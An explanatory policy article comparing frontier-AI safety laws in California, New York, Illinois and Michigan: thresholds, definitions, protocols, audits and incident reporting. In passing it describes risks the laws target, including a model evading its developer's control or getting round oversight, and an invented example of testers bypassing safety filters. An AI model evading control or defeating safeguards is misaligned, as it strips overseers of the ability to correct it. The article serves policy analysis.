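# State safety and security laws for large AI developers, and why they leave out deployers

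## What the state laws are and where they came from

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, and a similar bill is pending in Michigan's legislature. All four texts apply to the largest developers, the companies that train such models. A developer must write, publish and follow a safety protocol that sets out how it manages the risk that its models contribute to a disaster. It must also publish transparency reports on its risk assessments and, under the three enacted laws, notify the state of critical safety incidents. The Illinois law and the Michigan bill also require a yearly third-party audit. None of the four places these duties on deployers, the firms that use somebody else's model.

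"Disaster" has a narrow meaning in these texts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law better known as SB 315, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. The Michigan Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the pending HB 4668, uses the term "critical risk" and sets the threshold at more than 100 people. A biased hiring tool or a chatbot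 that gives one patient bad advice falls outside both definitions, however much harm it does.

### Developers, deployers, modifiers and users

Michigan and Illinois both define a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, built for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer trains the model on enormous quantities of text, code or images, using software that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the material well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. After testing, the developer usually either keeps the weights on its own or a partner's servers and sells access to the model, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

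Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about refills, opening hours and side effects. It rents access to a developer's model, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to the chain's stock records and adds its own logo. The chain is the deployer, and a customer who asks the assistant whether two medicines clash is the user. If the chain fine-tunes the model on its pharmacists' past conversations, or downloads an open model and removes its refusals, it becomes a downstream modifier, a deployer that has changed the model itself.

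One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer because it trains models and runs ChatGPT on them. Developers also use their models internally, sometimes well before release, to write code or run experiments. The Illinois law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use.

Illinois and Michigan define "deploy" differently. In the Illinois law, to "deploy" a frontier model (a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) means to make it available to a third party, so the deployer is typically the developer releasing its model. Michigan's definition also includes simply using a model, which would cover the pharmacy chain. The chain would still have no duties, though, because Michigan's duties apply only to a "large developer", a company that has spent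 heavily on computing power to build its own models.

### SB 1047, the veto and "trust but verify"

The first of these bills was California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 after strong pushback from industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), compares nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI and shows that SB 1047 was considerably more demanding than the bills that followed. The bill contained a "kill switch" provision, with duties concerning the full shutdown of a model and its copies or modified versions if they exceeded certain risk thresholds. It also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power and on auditors. CSIS's list of those with duties under the bill does not include deployers such as the pharmacy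 chain, so the omission of deployers goes back to SB 1047.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a study to guide later legislation. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, treated transparency as the key to progress on frontier safety and proposed that independent experts test models for vulnerabilities. It also supplied the idea of "trust but verify", now the usual label for this kind of law.

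*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces the reasoning behind the label to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious risks. One way out is to write a law mainly to produce evidence. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the means to check the companies' claims. Later legislators can then use the resulting record to write better rules.

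Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, put the idea into law. The California Senate gave its final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, and the bill became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that it was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Its duties began on 1 January 2026. The law requires transparency and reports of critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets a civil penalty that the state's Attorney General enforces, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

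SB 53 does less on the "verify" half than on the "trust" half. The bill had no audit clause at first. Legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, so a California developer need only disclose whether it used outside evaluators. The remaining checks on a company's claims are mostly the company's own incident reports, what its employees are willing to disclose, and the threat of a fine. Ziosi calls the law a critical first step but writes that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

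### New York, Michigan and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill than SB 53. An early State Senate version required an annual independent audit. It also barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CSIS reports that fierce opposition to the audit had formed by the time the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The signed text omits the audit requirement.

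Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on the condition that it be changed. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, celebrated a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to changes.

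The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals and replaces the 2025 text, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. The new version closely follows California's law, which has no counterpart to the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. New York also kept or added a few provisions of its own. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and the Department of Financial Services, best known for regulating banks and insurers, receives broad power to write further rules and enforce them. CSIS counts RAISE as one of only two frameworks in its comparison without whistleblower protection.

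Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's HB 4668 on 24 June 2025, the same month as the New York legislature's vote and three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill is much more like the early RAISE bill than the California law. HB 4668 and the early RAISE bill both use the term "safety and security protocol", require a yearly audit and base coverage on dollars spent on computing power. HB 4668 is the only one of the four texts to require a transparency report on a fixed schedule, at least once every 90 days, whether or not the company has released anything.

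The bill has moved mainly between committees. The House Judiciary Committee, which Lightner chairs, reported it in September 2025 and recommended sending it to Communications and Technology, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House* (2025). A week later the House moved it to Regulatory Reform, as Michigan Votes' *2025 House Bill 4668* records. It returned to Communications and Technology on 19 March 2026, the latest action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668*. The bill will lapse if it does not pass both chambers before Michigan's two-year session closes at the end of December 2026. Even if it were revived, it would need redrafting, because the duties in the introduced text start on 1 January 2026. HB 4668 is therefore unlikely to become law soon, and it matters mainly as the fullest surviving version of the stricter approach.

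Illinois's SB 315 follows the New York and California laws in most respects but goes further by requiring a third-party audit. The Daily Herald reported that in committee on 20 May 2026, a representative of TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that private parties would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Legislators responded with amendments on who may audit, what an audit includes and how to protect a company's proprietary information. The amendments addressed concerns from the AI developer Anthropic, among others. The bill had sponsors from both parties and passed both chambers by the end of May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The White House,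 by contrast, wants Congress to override state AI laws.

CSIS's general lesson from this history is that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. The state texts support this. Their central requirement is that developers write and publish a safety protocol, which makes mandatory the kind of commitment that twenty leading AI companies signed voluntarily in Seoul in May 2024. The Illinois audit clause does not fit the lesson well. Two states had considered the same clause and dropped it within the previous year, but Illinois enacted it with support from both parties. Four states are too few to show how strict a law can be and still pass.

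### Status and duties in December 2026

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Michigan HB 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force | Law, not yet in force | Law, not yet in force | Bill; last recorded action a referral to House committee, 19 March 2026 |
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; new text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 | None |
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as marked below | 1 January 2026, as introduced |
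| Safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Transparency report | With each new frontier model | With each new frontier model | With each new frontier model | At least every 90 days |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes; deadline varies with severity | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No general duty; the protocol must describe when the developer will report |
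| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure statement on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its safety protocol and audit requirements do not apply until 2028. From the 2027 date, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement, naming its owners and contact persons, on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. The duties on transparency reports and incident reports also begin then, because their clauses set no later date. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which is true only of the protocol and audit requirements.

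Because the Illinois requirements take effect in stages, a large developer's transparency report there must, throughout 2027, summarise risk assessments made under a safety protocol that the state does not yet require. This probably matters little in practice, because a company of that size will usually have needed such a document under California law since the start of 2026.

Other legislatures have similar bills. CSIS lists Massachusetts S. 2630, which was still at an early stage in June 2026 and, like California's law, would leave outside evaluation optional. A second Illinois bill, *HB4705*, would have required frontier model developers and any "large chatbot provider", a category defined by the product a company offers the public, to publish a safety and child protection plan. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, two months before SB 315 cleared the legislature.

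## Which companies count as large developers

Each of the four texts sets a numerical test instead of listing the companies it applies to, and a company must work out for itself whether it meets the test. Michigan's test uses dollars spent on computing power. California, New York and Illinois use the number of computing operations that went into a model, and then the company's revenue.

### Michigan's two cost tests

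The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a large developer as a company that has developed at least one foundation model using computing power worth $5 million or more and, within the preceding 12 months, has developed one or more foundation models using computing power worth $100 million or more in total. The bill values computing power at US cloud prices at the time of use, so a company that owns its data centres cannot fall below the thresholds by citing lower in-house costs.

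A company that trains a single model for $110 million meets both conditions, as does one that trains twenty models for $5 million each. A company that trains twenty-five models for $4 million each reaches the $100 million total but has no $5 million model, so it doesn't count as a large developer unless it trained a more expensive one in an earlier year. Few companies are likely to spend $100 million without ever training a $5 million model, so whether a company counts depends almost entirely on the $100 million condition.

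Because of the 12-month window, a company that finishes a $150 million model in March 2025 and then spends only $60 million on new models stops being a large developer in the spring of 2026, even if millions of people still use the older model. The bill also leaves open whether experiments and abandoned training runs count, so a company that spends $60 million on a final training run and $50 million on the trials leading up to it may or may not qualify as a large developer.

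Once a company qualifies, Michigan's duties cover all its foundation models, regardless of size. The company may exclude models that pose only a limited critical risk, but its safety protocol must explain how it does so.

### Operations and revenue in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) or has started a training run intended to exceed that number. An operation is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as a multiplication. The total includes later training. For example, if a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives scores, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

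A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory that belongs to a big technology group counts as large. Frontier developers below the threshold do not need a safety protocol, but they must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model (with details such as release date, languages and intended uses), report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. The law's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the Attorney General cannot use it against a smaller company that skips its report.

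The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same two thresholds as California. New York adopted them in March 2026 by amending its original act, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Under that version, a large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training such models.

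New York's law still differs from California's in two ways. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The geographical limit excludes hardly any developers, because a model that New Yorkers can use is presumably operating there.

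Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* objected that California, New York and Michigan were each defining large developers differently and that more states would add to the inconsistency. The New York amendment has resolved much of that problem. Michigan is now the only one of the four states with a different kind of test.

### What 10^26 operations cost

Estimating the cost of 10^26 operations makes the two kinds of test comparable. The estimate here uses round figures for illustration: a chip that peaks at 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of that peak during training, and rents for $2 an hour.

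- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour.
- 10^26 operations therefore take about 69 million chip-hours.
- At $2 an hour, the bill is about $139 million.

The result moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Peak operations per second | Share of peak achieved | Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 40% | $2 | $139 million |
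| 10^15 | 40% | $3 | $208 million |
| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $3 | $104 million |
| 2 × 10^15 | 40% | $2 | $69 million |

So a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations costs about as much as Michigan's $100 million threshold, to within a factor of two. New York originally paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, which suggests that its drafters made a similar estimate.

The two thresholds will diverge, though, as chips improve and rental prices fall. The fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more companies because crossing it will cost less, while Michigan's $100 million threshold will correspond to more computing power without any amendment. In the last row of the table, a company could train a frontier model for $69 million and stay below Michigan's threshold, provided it spent less than $31 million on other models that year.

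### Applying the tests to four companies

The four imaginary companies below show where the tests diverge. The costs use the first row of the table above.

| Company | Michigan | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with one model of 2 × 10^26 operations ($278 million of computing) and $40 million in revenue | Large developer | Frontier developer with the lighter duties |
| Software group with twenty models at $5 million each and $2 billion in revenue | Large developer | No duties |
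| Retailer with $10 billion in revenue that fine-tunes another company's open model | Unclear | Unclear |
| Bank with $30 billion in revenue that pays $200 million a year for access to a developer's model | No duties | No duties |

Start-ups are the hard case for a revenue test. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the bill's last weeks in the legislature, argued that if the danger lies in what a model can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a start-up builds it. The post conceded that the exemption had a practical justification, since compliance is expensive and applying the law in full to every new entrant could protect established companies from competition. As the bill advanced, California's legislators widened the exemption by raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns,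 according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The $500 million threshold also means that two companies with equally capable models have very different obligations if one has $490 million in revenue and the other has $510 million. *More on SB 53* added that the threshold counts revenue from any source, and that about 9,100 US companies had sales above it in 2024. That figure alone doesn't show how many companies count as large developers, since a hospital chain or a supermarket would also have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The post predicts that such companies will license models from others.

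The bank has no duties because it has not trained a model. It uses the developer's model through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's servers. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that buying an ordinary AI application does not automatically make a business a developer under New York's law. The bank's status is less clear if it pays the developer to fine-tune a private version on the bank's data. The training then runs on the developer's servers, but the bank has arguably "initiated" it, and none of the definitions addresses that arrangement.

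### Does the original training count?

The retailer's status depends on whether the law's wording counts a model's original training towards the total of a company that fine-tunes it. The retailer might, for example, download an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, then use another 10^22 to fine-tune it on customer-service transcripts, at a cost of about $14,000. If the original training counts, the fine-tuning makes the retailer a large frontier developer with the same duties as OpenAI. If only the retailer's own computing counts, it has used one ten-thousandth of the threshold and has no duties.

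Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the California statute seems to count computing for both "the original training run" and any fine-tuning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". He gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. It might also be unable to tell, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing went into Qwen.

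*More on SB 53* concluded the opposite, that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. It relied on the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". A commenter quoted the sentence about the original training run and asked why it would not apply.

The post's reading is the more convincing one in California, because Alibaba or some other company, not the retailer, used the 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The sentence about the original run still has a purpose on this reading, because it stops a developer from splitting its own training into stages and counting only the last.

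Illinois's definition is less clear. The engrossed bill, the version that one chamber had passed, omits the phrase about what "the person has used". It refers to anyone who trains a frontier model with enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. Courts in the two states could therefore treat the same facts differently.

Michigan's bill does not mention fine-tuning. If the cost of the original training counted, a student who used a home computer to fine-tune an open model that cost $150 million to train would become a large developer, because the bill has no revenue test to exclude them. A court would probably reject that reading as absurd, but adding one sentence to the bill would settle the question.

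Curl warns that the narrow reading also creates a problem, because application companies such as Cursor (coding), Harvey (legal work) and Character.AI (chatbot characters) could build on open models and offer products with abilities at or near the frontier while facing little oversight. He proposes counting all the computing behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He suggests that California's Department of Technology make this change. Under the final text, the department reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to amend the law.

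Colorado legislators wrote a clearer rule in SB 205, a law about algorithmic discrimination. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* notes that the law extended developers' obligations to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies an AI system.

### What it means to "deploy" a model

Some duties begin when a developer deploys a model, so when they start depends on how the law defines "deploy." In California and Illinois, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count. Illinois also excludes access mainly for research. A developer can therefore give an unreleased model to outside safety testers without first publishing a transparency report. According to Gluck, New York uses the same definition as California.

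The exclusion depends on the "primary purpose" of the access, which could cause disputes. A developer that sells early access to fifty customers and collects their feedback is both testing the model and doing business. To use the exclusion, it would have to argue that testing was the primary purpose.

Michigan's definition of deployment includes the developer's own use. Suppose a developer finishes its most capable model in March, lets its lawyers and accountants work with it, and releases it to the public in September. Under the Michigan bill, it deployed the model in March. If the model would pose a higher critical risk than the ones already in use, the transparency report for that period must explain why the company went ahead and what safeguards it put in place. California would not require the developer to publish anything about the model until September, but, like Illinois, it requires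 large frontier developers to send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments.

Michigan does not count use of a model as deployment if it is reasonably necessary to develop the model or to evaluate it or other models. Read literally, this exception covers using a model to test its successor but not to write the successor's code. If that reading is right, a developer that uses an unreleased model to write its successor's code has already deployed it. The drafters may not have intended this distinction, but it matters because AI research is one of the most consequential ways a developer can use a model in private.

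### Changes that somebody else makes

The definition of "deploy" also helps with the main drafting complaint in *More on SB 53*. California requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but the post found it unclear whose modifications count. If a stranger heavily alters an open model, the original developer may never hear about it, and couldn't get details from an anonymous modifier. Yet the developer might be fined for failing to report. The post proposed adding a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer.

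The final text does not contain that sentence. The danger was probably smaller than the post suggested, though, because the duty falls on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version. If someone else modifies a model and posts it online, the original developer has not made that version available to anyone.

Some doubt remains when a developer serves its customers' modified versions to the public from its own servers, since it could then be deploying each of them. A frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but it is unclear whether a copy that someone else has altered is still one of "its" models. Michigan avoids the transparency-report problem by referring to models that "the large developer has deployed or modified".

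Under these readings, the riskiest kind of modification can reach the public without a new transparency report from anyone. If a company removes the safeguards from an open frontier model and offers the result to customers, the original developer does not have to publish a report because it did not deploy that version, and the company that removed the safeguards is exempt because it did not do the original training.

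### Registration and disclosure statements

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois or New York. New York's statements go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

The statement works much like a business registration. The Illinois General Assembly requires:

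- the company's name and every name under which it does business;
- its main address and its offices in the state;
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns 50% or more;
- three contact persons, one of whom is responsible for answering the state's questions.

New York's list is nearly the same. Illinois developers must renew the statement every year and New York developers every two years, or sooner if ownership or other important details change. Both states divide the cost of running the programme among the registered companies and can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company operates without a valid statement. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

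Governor Hochul announced in September that registration would begin in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The registration portal has since opened, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it by 1 January. A state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against a company that failed to register.

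The statements list a developer's owners and contacts. They do not include the number of operations used to train each model, which determines whether the company had to register. An agency that suspects a company has failed to register would need other evidence. Anyone can look up a public company's revenue, but a training run leaves no public record unless the developer describes it.

### Smaller models and the number above the line

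The more basic criticism is that size is a poor guide to danger. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out large models regardless of their risk. The expert report he commissioned agreed that a threshold should also take account of risk evaluations and of a model's "downstream footprint", meaning how widely and in what ways people use it. SB 53 nevertheless relies only on the size of the model and the size of the company.

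Through distillation, a developer can train a large model and use it to teach a small one that nearly matches it. If the small model takes 10^25 operations to train, it costs about $14 million at the first set of prices above, and California, New York and Illinois don't treat it as a frontier model. Curl suggests that California may need to add the large model's computing to the small model's total. New York's original text addressed this with a $5 million rule for distilled models, which the amendment removed. Michigan's bill would cover the small model only if a large developer made it.

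SB 53's findings state that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. This order of priorities is defensible if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models and the state notices when cheaper models catch up.

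A computing threshold can also be applied earlier than a test of risk. A developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use before training begins, but it can't measure a model's dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must favour definitions that give such early answers and that outsiders can check. The computing threshold gives an early answer but is hard for outsiders to check.

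The law's process for updating which developers it covers is weaker than it was in draft. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the coverage by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the department, the first due by 1 January 2027. Any change to the thresholds now requires the legislature's approval. Ziosi includes the choice of companies among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

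For now the laws cover few models. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. A Mondaq article about the Illinois law, which Pritzker signed in July 2026, still put the number at "a handful", but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as high, so it covers more models.

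Those figures are counts of models, and one company may train many. The number of large frontier developers will grow more slowly than the number of frontier models, because a company must also earn more than $500 million a year to qualify. The registers in New York and Illinois should show how many large developers there are, or at least how many companies believe they qualify.

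## The safety protocol for critical risks

Large developers must publish and follow a safety protocol, but it has to address only critical risk (catastrophic risk in California and Illinois). The legal definition of that risk therefore determines how much of a developer's work the protocol must cover.

### What counts as a critical risk

In Michigan's bill, a critical risk is a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing or deploying a model will result in death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or in more than $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The bill writes the amount out in full as $1,000,000,000.00, but the House Fiscal Agency's analysis gives it as $1.0 million, and press reports have given both $100 million and $1 billion. The agency most likely typed "million" for "billion", and the $100 million may come from the computing test for large developers.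 If the threshold were $1 million, a single ransomware attack on a mid-sized company could qualify, and the protocol would have to cover ordinary cybercrime.

In California and Illinois, where the thresholds are more than 50 people or $1 billion, the harm must arise from a single incident. That condition can exclude losses that build up slowly. If a model acting on its own defrauded 20,000 people of $60,000 each over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 20,000 separate incidents. Michigan's phrase "an incident" is open to the same argument. Gluck notes that in California a fall in share value also does not count as property damage.

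None of these texts sets a minimum probability. Each developer judges how likely a disaster must be to count as a "foreseeable and material" risk that the protocol has to address.

The harm must also occur in one of the listed ways, and Michigan's requirement differs from the other two states' more than the similar wording suggests.

| Kind of incident | Michigan | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
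| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation and release of the weapon | Expert-level help from the model in creating or releasing it |
| Cyberattacks | Any attack that a model carries out or assists | Only attacks by a model with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model acts with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
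| Loss of control | Not listed separately | The model evades the control of its developer or user |

If a criminal gang directed a model throughout an attack on a power grid and caused $2 billion of damage, Michigan's definition would cover the attack because a model assisted it. On a plain reading, California's and Illinois's definitions would not, because people supervised the model throughout. This gap is surprising because legislators often cite hacking as a reason for these laws.

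The definitions also require a causal link. In California and Illinois, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. Michigan's bill requires that the developer's activity will "result in" the harm, and if another person inflicts it, the developer must have made that substantially easier or more likely. A model that saved a chemist a few hours of reading while he worked on a nerve agent probably would not meet either test, but one that helped him fix a failed synthesis he could not have fixed alone probably would meet both. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was narrower. According to Gluck, harm by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and someone could reasonably have prevented it.

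California and Illinois exclude three sources of risk, while Michigan has no such list. The first is information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military operation that used a model. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little to the main test.

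### What the protocol must contain

Michigan's bill lists twelve subjects for the protocol. The California Legislature lists ten, which the Illinois General Assembly copied. The table lists the subjects in the order a developer would use them.

| Step | Michigan | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | How the developer excludes models that pose limited critical risk | All the developer's frontier models |
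| Thresholds | When a critical risk becomes intolerable, any justification for that line, and what the developer will do beyond it | Which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, in several tiers if the developer wishes |
| Tests | Procedures for investigating critical risks, including evasion of control, misuse, modification, extra computing power and use of the model to create another | How the developer assesses a model against the thresholds, and how it uses third parties |
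| Safeguards | The measures, and how the developer assesses their efficacy and limitations | Mitigations based on the test results, and how third parties assess them |
| Decision to deploy | The procedure for deciding whether and how to deploy a model that poses critical risks | Review of assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use |
| Security | Protection of models within the developer's control from insiders and outsiders | Protection of unreleased model weights |
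| Internal use | No separate item, but "deploy" includes use | A separate item, including the risk that a model gets round oversight |
| Response | What happens if a critical risk materialises or is imminent, and when and to whom the developer reports incidents | How the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents |
| Changes to a model | When the developer reassesses a model after modifying it, widening access or combining it with other software | When a modification is large enough to require a new transparency report |
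| Revision of the protocol | The conditions for changing it | The criteria for updating it |
| Other items | Which parts are detailed enough for independent assessment, which experts see unredacted versions, and other roles for disinterested outsiders | Use of national and international standards, and internal governance |

Michigan's threshold is a level of risk, so a developer would have to describe how much danger it considers intolerable. California's is a level of capability, and a model that could help with a weapon may still pose little risk if its safeguards block the relevant requests. A California developer must define the capabilities that call for a closer look and describe its mitigations, but the list does not expressly require it to state how much risk may remain afterwards.

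Michigan is also more specific about testing. The protocol must explain how the developer's tests account for two possibilities. A model that fails at a task once may succeed if someone runs it a thousand times, and an open model that refuses harmful requests may comply after someone fine-tunes the refusals away. The protocol still doesn't have to include any particular test, and Gluck makes the same observation about California's law.

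The phrase "unreleased model weights" leaves some doubt about which models California's security provision covers, a problem Michigan's wording avoids. The phrase clearly covers a model still in development, but a developer might claim that it excludes a model the public already uses through a website. The better reading is that those weights remain unreleased as long as they stay on the developer's servers, since a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

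California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject on its list, but sets no minimum for any of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published to comply with SB 53, states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. This probably satisfies the item on third parties, although it doesn't commit the company to consulting anyone. Michigan's bill would require a description "in detail", but only "as applicable".

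### A worked example: biological weapons

OpenAI's framework sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or only minor help to experts. A tier 2 model can meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. A tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

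OpenAI measures the help a model gives at tier 2 against the tools available in 2021. A comparison with current tools would become more lenient over time, because each new generation of models would look like only a small improvement on the last.

Here is how a new model might move through the framework. The steps are OpenAI's, but the scores and the particular safeguards are invented.

1. OpenAI runs automated tests before release, with cut-offs that it set in advance. A score below 40 out of 100 on questions about failed laboratory procedures would help rule out tier 2. The model scores 55. That does not prove that the model has reached tier 2, but the company can no longer use the test to rule it out.
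2. The company gathers slower and more expensive evidence. Biologists try to get dangerous help from the model, and outside evaluators may run their own tests. OpenAI treats what they find as a lower bound, because users may later discover better ways to draw out the model's abilities.
3. OpenAI weighs all the evidence and still can't rule out tier 2. It has treated earlier models as over a threshold in that situation, and does so again here.
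4. Engineers add filters that block dangerous answers, and staff review suspicious accounts. Testers then get past these safeguards in 3 of 1,000 attempts.
5. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If it is not, OpenAI must hold the model back until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If it is, the company may release the model and must document why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

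The framework has no rule for deciding whether three successes in 1,000 attempts is low enough. The answer would depend on what the testers obtained, how many people will use the model and how quickly staff would notice an attack in preparation, so two careful people could follow all five steps and disagree about the release. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but its leadership makes the final decision.

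### The developer's own standard or a release ban

The states deliberately leave this judgement to the developer. Each developer sets its own standard, is legally required to meet it, and can be fined if it doesn't. Nobody in state government has to approve the standard first.

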